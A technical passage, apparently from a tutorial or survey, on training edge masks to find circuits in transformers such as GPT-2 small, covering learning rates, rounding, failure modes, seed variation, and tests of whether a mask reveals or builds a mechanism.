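Only the search after training enforces the target, and it sometimes kept a very different number of nodes from the number that training had left open. The comparison also depends on how well the optimizer works, since a badly tuned search finds a needlessly large circuit. Results were poor in the first rounds of tuning and improved dramatically by the last, so Gao and colleagues retuned the settings for every model and task.

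### Learning rates and steps

The published settings vary widely:

| Study | Learning rate for gates | Length of training | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.2 | 30 epochs | scheduled weight |
| Li and Janson | 0.01 to 0.15 | 10,000 batches | fixed weight |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 0.8 (1 for single-template IOI) | 3,000 steps | rising target |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B | 0.8 | 6,000 steps | rising target |

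These rates are high compared with those in ordinary training. Cao and colleagues trained their output layer at 0.00005, 4,000 times lower than the rate for their gates. A gate's parameter has to change a lot for the gate to close, for example from 1 to −3, and Adam typically moves it by no more than about the learning rate in one step. Moving that far takes at least 400 steps at a rate of 0.01 and five at 0.8. A short run at a low rate can therefore end before some gates have had time to close, which gives a larger circuit for the same penalty weight.

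### Rounding to a size

Any cut-off on the trained gates keeps the highest-scoring ones, so choosing a cut-off is the same as keeping the top $k$. The rules differ in what determines $k$.

A cut-off of 0.5 keeps every gate that ends above it. Edge Pruning instead keeps a share of gates equal to the average gate value. The two rules can give very different circuit sizes. Suppose 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 gates end at 1 and all the others near 0.02. The cut-off of 0.5 keeps 300 edges. The average is about 0.029, so Edge Pruning's rule keeps 944, and tiny differences among nearly closed gates determine which 644 edges it adds. Searching for a cut-off that gives a chosen size has the same weakness if that cut-off falls among gates with similar values.

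The choice of cut-off matters little when training has separated the gates clearly, as uniform gradient sampling did for Li and Janson. Their hard concrete runs left many parameters near zero, but Li and Janson still used a cut-off of 0.5 because including edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance. A published cut-off may apply to either the gate or the parameter. With the noise-free hard concrete formula, a gate of 0.5 corresponds to a parameter of 0, while a parameter of 0.5 corresponds to a gate of 0.65.

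Edges that aren't on an open path from input to output should not count towards the circuit's size. Li and Janson close these edges in every random draw during training, so the mask never depends on them.

### Tracing size against faithfulness

A researcher can't tell from a single circuit whether a few more edges would have helped. To find out, they can train masks for a range of targets or penalty weights, round each one, and plot its faithfulness against its number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues did this by varying the edge target and holding the node target roughly fixed. Their runs on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes each, so ten targets with three random seeds would take most of a day.

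*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition that scored entries across many circuit sizes and accepted either several circuits or one set of importance scores. Ranking edges with a single trained mask can give poor circuits at some sizes, because the best small circuit need not be part of the best larger one. Suppose edges $a$ and $b$ together give a KL divergence of 0.3, edges $c$, $d$ and $e$ together give 0.05, and either set is useless if incomplete. A mask trained to keep three edges ranks $c$, $d$ and $e$ highest, so its top two edges are useless on their own, although $a$ and $b$ would make a good two-edge circuit. Li and Janson point out that adding an edge can even make a circuit worse.

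Training also removes information needed to rank the gates. The sparsity term pushes each gate to be clearly open or closed at one circuit size, and once a gate is firmly open, its exact score is a poor guide to its importance. The problem may be mild near the trained size. When Caples and colleagues varied the penalty on autoencoder latents, most latents in the smaller circuits also appeared in the larger ones.

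The resulting curve often has a bend, beyond which extra edges add little faithfulness. With fewer edges, faithfulness can drop sharply. The pronoun circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues drew in full has about 70 edges, an accuracy of 55% and a KL divergence of 0.49. They chose such a sparse circuit because denser ones were too unwieldy to print. In Haider and colleagues' tests, an Edge Pruning circuit of roughly 360 edges for the same task had an accuracy of 98.8% and a KL divergence of 0.07.

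A bend can also be an artefact of the axes. If the KL divergence is proportional to $1/n$ for a circuit of $n$ edges, the curve has no special point. Yet it seems to bend near 316 edges when plotted from 100 to 1,000, and near 3,162 when plotted from 1,000 to 10,000. The apparent bend is where the curve is parallel to the line between its ends, at the square root of the product of the two limits. A bend is more convincing if it appears at the same size with logarithmic axes and other random seeds, and if the edges lost there have a recognizable function.

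### Picking a point without the test data

Choosing a circuit by its test score inflates that score. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it learns connections between a model's last-layer features and the model's predictions. Without a sparsity penalty, accuracy was 99.36% on the training data and 71.10% on the test data. A small penalty raised test accuracy to 72.77%, and the study selected that penalty because it gave the highest test accuracy. For comparison, if ten settings are equally good and each score has a random error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

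A sounder procedure is to split the prompts into three sets, fit the masks on the training set, choose the circuit size on the validation set, and score the final circuit once on the test set. Bhaskar and colleagues used 150 training, 150 validation and 12,240 test prompts for the greater-than task. They also reported the last checkpoint of every run, which avoids selecting one that scored well by chance. Mueller and colleagues go further and keep a private test set for their benchmark, alongside a public one for developing methods.

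Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a size before looking at the curve. For example, they might choose the smallest circuit whose validation KL divergence is below a stated limit. With 150 validation prompts and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference is too small to show that one circuit is better than another.

Small training sets affect the curve too. Edge Pruning trains for 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, which repeats a set of 200 prompts 480 times, so the mask can easily overfit to them. On IOI, the circuit Edge Pruning found with 200 prompts was less faithful than an equally sparse one found with 100,000. Adding prompts may therefore produce a smaller circuit at a required level of faithfulness, without changing the penalty or the target.

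## How mask training goes wrong and how to detect it

A training run always produces a mask, even when the search fails. Some failures are visible in the training curves. In others, the run finds a faithful circuit of the requested size, but a second run would not reproduce it.

### Gates that stop partway

The *rounding gap* is the change in behaviour when a researcher rounds the trained gates to 0 or 1. It appears when the network depends on partly open gates. Suppose two groups of edges produce a logit difference of 3.5, and a removed edge contributes nothing. Ten edges would add 0.3 each if fully open, and their gates stand at 0.9, so together they add 2.7. Another 400 would add 0.1 each, and their gates stand at 0.02, so together they add 0.8. Rounding at 0.5 opens the ten fully, which adds 0.3, and shuts the 400, which removes 0.8, so the logit difference falls to 3.0. Because such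 errors partly cancel, a small rounding gap doesn't prove that the gates were nearly binary.

Running the validation prompts with the trained gates and again with the rounded ones shows whether rounding changes the results. A histogram of the trained gates should have one peak near 0, another near 1, and little in between. If plain gates stop in the middle, the remedy is to draw their values at random during training, as hard concrete gates and Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling do.

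It can be unclear which mask a published score refers to. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* gives its errors after rounding and says that Bhaskar and colleagues report theirs differently, although Bhaskar and colleagues define the circuit by its rounded gates.

### Gates that close too early

A hard concrete gate gets a gradient from the task loss only when it is partly open. At the usual temperature, the share of draws that leave it partly open falls from 19% at $\theta = -3$ to 1.2% at $\theta = -6$ and 0.16% at $\theta = -8$. With one draw per step, a gate at $\theta = -8$ gets this gradient about five times in 3,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.8, ten steps in the same direction can move $\theta$ from 0 to −8, so a little early noise can determine whether a gate ends up open or closed.

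Edges in series can also keep each other off. In the toy network, the direct route runs from the embedding to the head and from the head to the output. If the edge into the head is off, the head produces its counterfactual output, so opening the edge to the output changes nothing. If the edge to the output is off, changing what the head receives has no effect. When both are off, neither gate has a gradient. Random gates can solve this, but each gate gets a gradient only on draws where it is partly open and the other gate is not zero. If both have $\theta = -3$, this happens for each gate on about 4% of draws.

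If gates close but never reopen, the search has become greedy, like ACDC, and has lost the main advantage of training the gates together. Counting the gates that cross 0.5 in each direction between checkpoints shows whether this is happening. Possible remedies are a lower learning rate, a slower rise in the target sparsity, and a limit on how far parameters can move, like the clamp that Gao and colleagues used. Bhaskar and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 200 steps on CodeLlama-13B.

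### Sparsity that collapses or stalls

A fixed penalty can make the empty circuit the best solution. If the empty circuit has a KL divergence of 3.0 and the best useful circuit has 300 edges and a divergence of 0.2, any penalty above 2.8/300, or about 0.009 per edge, gives the empty circuit a lower total loss. The KL divergence then settles at the empty circuit's value, and the network gives the counterfactual prompt's answers. Lowering the penalty or introducing it later should fix this.

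An empty circuit that scores well points to a mistake in the data. If the counterfactual prompts have the same answers as the originals, the circuit can match the model without any edges.

In the opposite failure, sparsity stops rising while its multipliers keep growing. Bhaskar and colleagues ran into this when they trained edge gates alone, and added node gates to fix it. They also switched off dropout because it made the optimization noisy. They had to change the multipliers' own learning rate from model to model, using 0.8 for GPT-2 small, 0.4 for CodeLlama-13B, and 0.001 and 0.0001 for two small transformers compiled from programs.

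### Edges that lead nowhere

Rounding the mask can keep an edge but cut the path that made it useful. Training may also leave such dead edges open. They don't affect the task loss, so only the sparsity term can close them, and a term with a sparsity target does little to close more edges once the circuit has met that target.

The remedy is to trace backwards from the output and forwards from the embedding, drop every edge that is not on a complete path between them, and report the edge count before and after. Dropping these edges must not change the output under counterfactual ablation. If it does, the evaluation code is running a different circuit from the one it reports.

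Zero and mean ablation need more care because a component whose inputs have all been replaced by constants still outputs a constant, which is generally neither zero nor the component's average output. An edge leaving that component can then affect the answer even though it carries no information about the prompt. Dropping the edge may change the score, and any explanation of the circuit should include the constant.

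### Masks that fit the training prompts

Even with only one bit per edge, a mask gives the optimizer many ways to choose edges that suit particular names or sentences. There are about $2^{5480}$ ways to keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, while the answers to 200 two-name prompts can form only $2^{200}$ patterns.

A mask is overfitting if its validation loss stops falling, or rises, while its training loss keeps falling. Training on more prompts helps, and with Edge Pruning it adds little time. The validation prompts should include templates that aren't in the training set, because putting new names in an old template is a weak test of overfitting. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* trained its masks on a single arrangement of five sequences and acknowledges that further experiments should use more arrangements and separate training and test data.

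### When either of two heads will do

A run can avoid all these failures and still return one of several equally good masks. Suppose two heads feed a unit that fires if either is on. Let each gate be a coin toss that comes up open with probability $p_1$ or $p_2$. The loss is 1 if both heads are off and 0 otherwise, and each open gate costs 0.1. The expected total is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + 0.1\,(p_1+p_2).$$

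The training objective is 0.1 if the mask keeps one head, 0.2 if it keeps both, and 1 if it keeps neither. A sparse mask therefore keeps one head, but the objective is the same whichever head it keeps.

Gradient descent on the probabilities raises $p_1$ at the rate $(1-p_2) - 0.1$ and $p_2$ at the rate $(1-p_1) - 0.1$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(p_1 - p_2) = p_1 - p_2,$$

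so any difference between the two grows exponentially. If they start at 0.73 and 0.72, $p_1$ rises at 0.18 and $p_2$ at 0.17. Eventually $p_1$ reaches 1. The other head is then useless, and the penalty drives $p_2$ to 0. If the random seed had put $p_2$ slightly ahead, the circuit would contain the other head. Real heads are seldom exactly equal, but the closer they are, the more the seed matters.

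### Which parts each method recovers

Chen and colleagues looked for such arrangements in GPT-2 small on IOI, along with AND pairs, where both edges are necessary, and ADDER pairs, whose effects add up. These are typical effects of a pair on the output, measured as a change in KL divergence:

| Edges left on | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| one | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
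| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find OR and AND pairs of edges, they ran each search in two directions. A *noising* search, the usual kind, looks for the edges that must keep their real values to preserve the model's answer. A *denoising* search starts from the counterfactual prompt and looks for the edges that must keep their counterfactual values to preserve that prompt's answer while the rest of the model receives real values. In an OR pair, one real value is enough to activate the unit, so a denoising search has to keep both edges counterfactual. In an AND pair, one counterfactual value is enough to turn the unit off, so the search needs to keep only one.

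| Search | Direction | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ACDC) | noising | all | some | all |
| Attribution patching | noising | all | none | all |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning) | noising | all | some | all |
| Greedy (ACDC) | denoising | some | all | all |
| Attribution patching | denoising | none | all | all |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning) | denoising | some | all | all |

By this account, the smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A sparse mask trained for faithfulness alone should therefore be incomplete wherever the model has backups, however well the optimizer works.

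Combining the two directions recovers the missing edges. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues trained a separate mask for each direction and averaged the two, because the objectives' gradients could interfere in joint training. On IOI, the model's accuracy was 0.55 after removing an ordinary 500-edge circuit and 0.43 after removing a combined circuit of the same size. A completeness loss, as in DiscoGP, also discourages dropping backups from the circuit.

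Chen and colleagues' labels for individual edges are less reliable. They call an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do. But according to their table, a noising mask finds some OR edges, and the denoising mask finds those too, so the rule mislabels them as ADDER. This may partly explain why they find that learned masks recover many more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges. The scheme also can't represent other relationships, such as a unit that fires only when exactly one input is on.

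### How much the seed changes

In their 12-seed runs, Bhaskar and colleagues set the target sparsity to 97.5% for IOI, 99% for greater-than and 97% for pronouns. Sparsity and KL divergence barely changed between seeds, but the selected edges varied. The typical intersection over union between two runs was 0.5 to 0.7, which means that circuits of equal size share 67% to 82% of their edges. Two random IOI circuits at 97.5% sparsity would share about 2.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

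Another of their experiments offers a way to look for the redundant ones. They removed each edge of a circuit in turn, once from the full model and once from the circuit, and compared the damage. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. But removing some edges had no effect on the model and a small effect on the circuit, as you'd expect if the mask had dropped a backup that the model had.

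Chen and colleagues attribute much of the variation between seeds to OR gates. Over 30 seeds, they counted the edges that appear in only one circuit of each pair. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, this count was about 90 edges lower for pairs of combined circuits than for ordinary pairs. The reduction was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for attribution patching. If 1,000-edge circuits overlapped as much as those of Bhaskar and colleagues, an ordinary pair would differ by roughly 350 to 670 edges, so the combined search would remove between an eighth and a quarter of the variation. Averaging two masks should also reduce noise by itself, so a comparison with the average of two *noising* masks would show how much of the reduction is due to OR gates.

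A common response to seed variation is to keep only the edges that appear in most runs. This can fail when the model has backup heads. If each run keeps one of two equal heads with equal probability, 12 seeds will split six to six in 23% of cases, and a rule that requires more than half the runs will discard both heads. With three interchangeable heads, the rule will probably discard all three. The edges that remain therefore have to be run together as a circuit before anyone relies on them. Comparing runs can also reveal interchangeable heads, because the runs that keep one tend to drop the other.

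### Different circuits for different mechanisms?

If two runs on the same task can produce circuits this different, a difference between the circuits for two tasks is hard to interpret. Two studies reached opposite conclusions from such differences.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* trained a small transformer on interleaved sequences of vectors. Each sequence follows its own hidden rule and has its own label. When a label reappears, the model must predict the next vector of that sequence, and then the one after it. The study ran Edge Pruning separately for these two predictions:

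| Circuit | Edges | Error on first prediction | Error on second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| For the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| For the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits share no edges, which the study presents as a sign of mostly distinct mechanisms. But two random circuits of these sizes would share only 0.24 edges on average, so they would usually have no overlap either. The study reports no repeated runs for the same prediction, so it is unclear how much overlap to expect from a single mechanism.

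In their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits, three for each of five word samples in each of five models. These circuits also differed in structure, but edges found for one word-frequency range helped on the others. A core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

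To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the tests found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. The smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect on the copying task was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so smaller specializations may exist.

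The two studies don't contradict each other. The recall study compares circuits for two predictions, and each circuit does badly on the other's prediction. Its best evidence for two mechanisms comes from the unpruned model, where replacing the label with another sequence's label ruined the first prediction but hardly affected the second. The lack of overlap between the circuits adds little to that evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used a different method, ACDC. Their results show that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, but they don't measure how often learned masks produce such differences.

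### One circuit for two mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide a difference between tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks and searched for one circuit. In one mixture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to either add numbers or recall which object was in which box. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges.

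| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture of addition and boxes does each task about as well as, or better than, the circuit specialized for that task. Of its edges, 28% are in both specialized circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the boxes circuit, and 2% are in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

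A circuit found on one variant of a task may also fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in IOI, and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. Edge overlap was a poor guide to these outcomes, with a median of 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did.

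They used attribution patching, a refined version of it, and direct measurement of each edge's effect, but no learned masks. A mask seems vulnerable to the same problem because its loss is averaged over prompts, so it can keep an edge that helps on half of them. With a much tighter limit on edges, a mask might instead keep one mechanism and fail on prompts that use the other. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual attribution scores and searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by running each circuit on the other groups.

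### A checklist of runs and plots

1. Before training, run the mask with every gate open and with every gate shut. The open mask should have a KL divergence of zero, and the shut one should give the counterfactual prompts' answers.
2. Save a checkpoint every 50 to 100 steps. Plot the training and validation losses together, and the sparsity with its target and multipliers.
3. At the same checkpoints, plot a histogram of the gates and count how many have closed and how many have reopened.
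4. After training, report the validation loss three times: with the trained gates, after rounding, and after dropping edges that are not on a complete path.
5. Repeat the run with at least five seeds, and with different samples of prompts. Plot how often each edge survives, and look for edges that replace one another.
6. Run the edges common to most seeds as a circuit, then the edges found by any seed. A large difference between the two suggests redundancy.
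7. Remove the circuit from the full model. If the behaviour survives, train a denoising mask to look for backups.
8. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, compare their overlap with the overlap between seeds, and test each circuit on the other's prompts.
9. Plot the final circuit's loss prompt by prompt. If the losses form separate clusters, train a mask on each cluster and test it on the others.

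## Testing whether the mask found a mechanism or built one

A masked network can perform a task reliably without showing how the full model performs it. Choosing which parts to keep is a form of learning, so it can create an ability as well as reveal one. Suppose three heads contribute 3, 2.5 and −2 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, and a removed head contributes nothing. The full model's logit difference is 3.5 in favor of "Mary". A mask that keeps only the third head changes the difference to −2, so the masked network predicts the name of the person who gives the drink, even on new prompts, while the full model still predicts "Mary".

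### Masks on untrained networks

A network with random weights has no learned abilities to find, so whatever a masked version can do must come from the choice of mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained a coin-toss gate for each weight. They didn't train an output layer. In a second version, they also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. These are the accuracies on test images, where guessing gives 10%:

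| Task and network | Mask on random weights | Mask, constants and rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Small photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) tested masks on random networks using ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each random weight a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and trained the scores with a straight-through estimator. A masked random Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy with 20.6 million weights. A ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights also reached 73.3%, and training all 69 million weights of the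 Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

Masking can also make a transformer with random weights perform a task. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built every layer of a translation model by applying different masks to the same random weights. With pretrained word embeddings, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark.

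Zhou's and Ramanujan's teams found masks that were accurate on images outside the training set, so the masks had learned rules that generalize. Accuracy on held-out prompts can therefore show that a mask hasn't memorized its training examples, but not that the model already had the ability.

### Why a large random network contains almost any small one

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that such masks exist. Their target is any network $F$ with $l$ layers, bounded weights and ReLU units, which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$. They take a random network with $2l$ layers and enough units in each. With high probability, some mask turns it into a network $\tilde G$ for which

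$$\big|\tilde G(x) - F(x)\big| \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ of length at most } 1.$$

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input $x$ by 0.3. A hidden unit with incoming weight $W$ and outgoing weight $u$ contributes $u \cdot \text{ReLU}(Wx)$. A unit with $W = 0.5$ and $u = 0.6$ therefore contributes $0.3x$ when $x$ is positive, and one with $W = -0.6$ and $u = -0.5$ contributes $0.3x$ when $x$ is negative. Each contributes nothing otherwise, so if the mask keeps both units, they add up to $0.3x$ for every $x$.

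The random network only has to contain two such units. If its weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about one unit in 166 has a positive $u$ and a product $uW$ within 0.01 of 0.3, and the same fraction has a negative $u$ and a product in that range. Among 1,000 units, the chance that at least one kind is missing is about 0.5%. Repeating the construction for every weight reproduces a layer, and stacking the results reproduces the network. The random network is twice as deep because each target layer takes two random layers.

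Later proofs need far fewer units because they let the mask add several random values. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so the sum of one of them will probably be very close to the target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to attention. An attention score depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so these two matrices can serve as the two random layers. The result covers transformers without normalization layers, but GPT-2 and most other language models have them.

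These theorems show that a mask exists but don't show that training will find it. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. But gradient descent did find good masks in the image experiments.

A mask with coarser gates is less able to build a new mechanism. Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only as powerful as training an output layer on random features. That method can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. Edge masks over heads and MLPs are also coarse, but the theorems don't cover them.

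### Giving a trained network a new task

Circuit researchers mask trained networks, which offer a mask much better material. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and trained a mask and a new output layer for each of several other tasks. They compared this with training only the output layer and with fine-tuning the whole network:

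| Task | Output layer only | Mask and output layer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 63.5% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Car models | 45.3% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Flower species | 80.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Painters | 50.5% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 41.5% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

The masks removed only 4.5% of the weights for flowers and 34.1% for painters, yet they worked about as well as fine-tuning. The original network had learned to sort photographs by what they show, which didn't require telling 195 painters apart. Its features contain useful information about painters, since the output layer alone reaches 50.5%. But the mask doesn't show that the network already had a painter-recognition circuit.

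### Fewer bits, less room to build

One reply is that circuit masks involve far fewer choices. The number of bits needed to specify a mask measures this freedom. Keeping $k$ of $n$ parts takes

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

bits, which gives these approximate figures for masks from this and earlier sections:

| Mask | Gates | Kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million weights | 30% | 61 million |
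| DiscoGP, IOI in GPT-2 small (weights only) | 85 million weights | 1.79% | 11 million |
| Edge Pruning, instruction prompts in CodeLlama-13B | 3,872,820 edges | 1,041 | 14,000 |
| Edge Pruning, IOI in GPT-2 small | 32,491 edges | 2.5% | 5,500 |

Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this freedom matters. On small photographs, their masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights and worst when they kept almost none or almost all. The number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. Accuracy also rose when the researchers kept the same number of weights but selected them from a wider random network, so part of the benefit came from having more weights to choose from.

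A mask of a few thousand bits is therefore unlikely to build IOI out of random parts. This argument is much weaker for weight masks like DiscoGP's, and it doesn't rule out a mask combining *trained* parts in a new way. In the opening example, choosing one head out of three takes less than two bits and reverses the network's rule. The 72-bit masks of Cao and colleagues also show that a few choices can have a large effect when the parts are already useful.

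### What the loss and the replacement values rule out

A second reply is that many circuit searches train the mask to match the full model's outputs instead of training it to solve a task. The KL loss would penalize the reversed rule, because the full model prefers "Mary". It also wouldn't reward a mask for recognizing painters if the full network's outputs don't name them. Counterfactual ablation keeps the mask from relying on the unusual states that zero ablation might cause.

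Together these restrictions prevent a mask from building a behaviour that the model lacks, but it can still build a different route to a behaviour that the model has. Suppose two heads each add 3.5 to the logit difference, but a later MLP reads the second head and subtracts the same 3.5. The full model's logit difference is 3.5, and all of it effectively comes from the first head. A mask can reproduce it by keeping the first head's edge to the output, or by keeping the second head's edge to the output and closing that head's edge to the MLP. Both circuits match the model perfectly and have the same size, but the second relies on a contribution that the model normally cancels.

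Removing the circuit's edge between the second head and the output doesn't expose the problem in the full model. The MLP still subtracts 3.5, so the logit difference falls to zero and the edge looks essential. Removing the whole head also stops the MLP's subtraction. The difference then stays at 3.5, so the model doesn't need the head.

### Trained weights compared with random ones

A third reply is that masks do better on trained networks than on random ones. Mallya and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, again training an output layer along with each mask. Accuracy on bird species was 81.6% with ImageNet weights and 33.8% with random weights. It was 71.3% and 35.3% on painters, and 79.9% and 56.3% on sketches. Cao and colleagues' parsing scores also fell sharply when they reset BERT's encoder.

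Such gaps show that the mask relies on something the network learned in training, but not that the network uses it for the task in question. The ImageNet weights double the accuracy on painters, even though the ImageNet network was never trained to identify them. A random-weight control can therefore detect a mask that builds an ability without using what the network learned, but not one that assembles a new ability from trained parts.

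### Recovering circuits known in advance

A more direct check is to search a network whose mechanism is already known. Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, on two short programs. One computes what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered every edge of both circuits and no others.

This is encouraging, but the test is an easy one. Bhaskar and colleagues used different settings for the two programs, and it is easier to tell when settings need more work if the right answer is known, as it is not in an ordinary model. Compiled networks also contain little outside the true circuit from which a mask could build a false one. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench*.

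InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that are closer to ordinary ones but still have known circuits. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to particular components, then replaced components' activations with their values on another input during training. They trained the network to change its output as the program implies when the replaced component had been assigned a step, and to keep its output the same otherwise. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

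On 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues measured how well several methods separate the true edges from the rest. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, whether the masks covered nodes or edges. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen node-mask score about 74% of the time. Edge masks came closer to ACDC, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of a refined version of attribution patching. Gupta and colleagues suggest that very small gradients in these models may have worsened the masks' results. The study did not test Edge Pruning.

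GPT-2 small also has known circuits, in the weaker sense that people worked them out by hand. Edge Pruning identified the components of these circuits about as well as ACDC did, scoring slightly better on IOI and slightly worse on greater-than. Bhaskar and colleagues give this comparison little weight because the people who found the circuits also tested one ablation at a time and could have missed interactions.

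All these tests measure whether a search can find a mechanism that is present, not what it returns when the mechanism is absent. Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so a mask has fewer trained parts to recombine than it would in a language model.

### When a better score means a worse circuit

Even if several circuits produce the same outputs, the true one might still score highest. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the weaker claim that, of two equally large circuits, the more faithful one also gives the model's answers more often. They started from ten InterpBench circuits and four circuits found by hand, and swapped some of each circuit's parts for parts outside it. They then measured each circuit's KL divergence on 100 prompts and checked its answers on 100 others. For most tasks, an answer counted as right if it matched the full model's,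 even when the model was wrong.

When the removed parts were given resampled activations, the circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four hand-studied tasks. Under zero ablation, this happened in 53.4% of pairs on the greater-than task, and the circuit with the lower divergence was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Geng and colleagues always measured the answers with resampling, so the difference comes from how the removed parts were replaced when computing the KL divergence.

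Known circuits could also score below worse ones. On one InterpBench model, this happened in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation, with an average gap of 61 points. Among circuits found by search methods, including an edge version of subnetwork probing, the KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with resampling.

Some of these reversals are unsurprising, because KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things, and circuits with nearly equal scores can swap ranks on new prompts. The average gaps on the edited versions of the hand-found circuits were only 1.2 to 4.0 points with resampling. The large gaps under zero ablation are harder to explain this way. Geng and colleagues attribute them to the replaced signals, which give the remaining parts inputs they don't normally receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model,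 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

Answer agreement can't identify the mechanism either, because it measures only outputs. If the search objective can score another circuit higher than the known one, a better optimizer may end up further from the mechanism, and agreement between repeated runs won't reveal the error.

### When an intervention misleads

Changing activations inside the network gives more information than looking at outputs alone, but it can also mislead. Researchers sometimes replace a hidden state's component along one direction with its value from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can change the answer as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

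Two coordinates are enough to produce the effect. In a simple example, the first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, although later components would respond if it changed. Neither coordinate carries the answer to the output. Inserting the John prompt's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the Mary prompt changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the second coordinate can then switch the answer to "John". Makelov and colleagues call such a route a *dormant parallel pathway*.

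A gate on a whole head can't select a diagonal direction, so a head or edge mask doesn't produce this exact illusion. Bhaskar and colleagues still cite the illusion when they warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

### A protocol for telling discovery from construction

The steps below use an edge mask for IOI as an example. Each control should have the same number of edges, training prompts and training steps as the original search.

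1. **Write down the predictions.** Before running any test, state what each important part of the circuit carries and how the answer should change if that part takes its value from another prompt. A bare list of edges makes no such predictions, so this step requires some interpretation.

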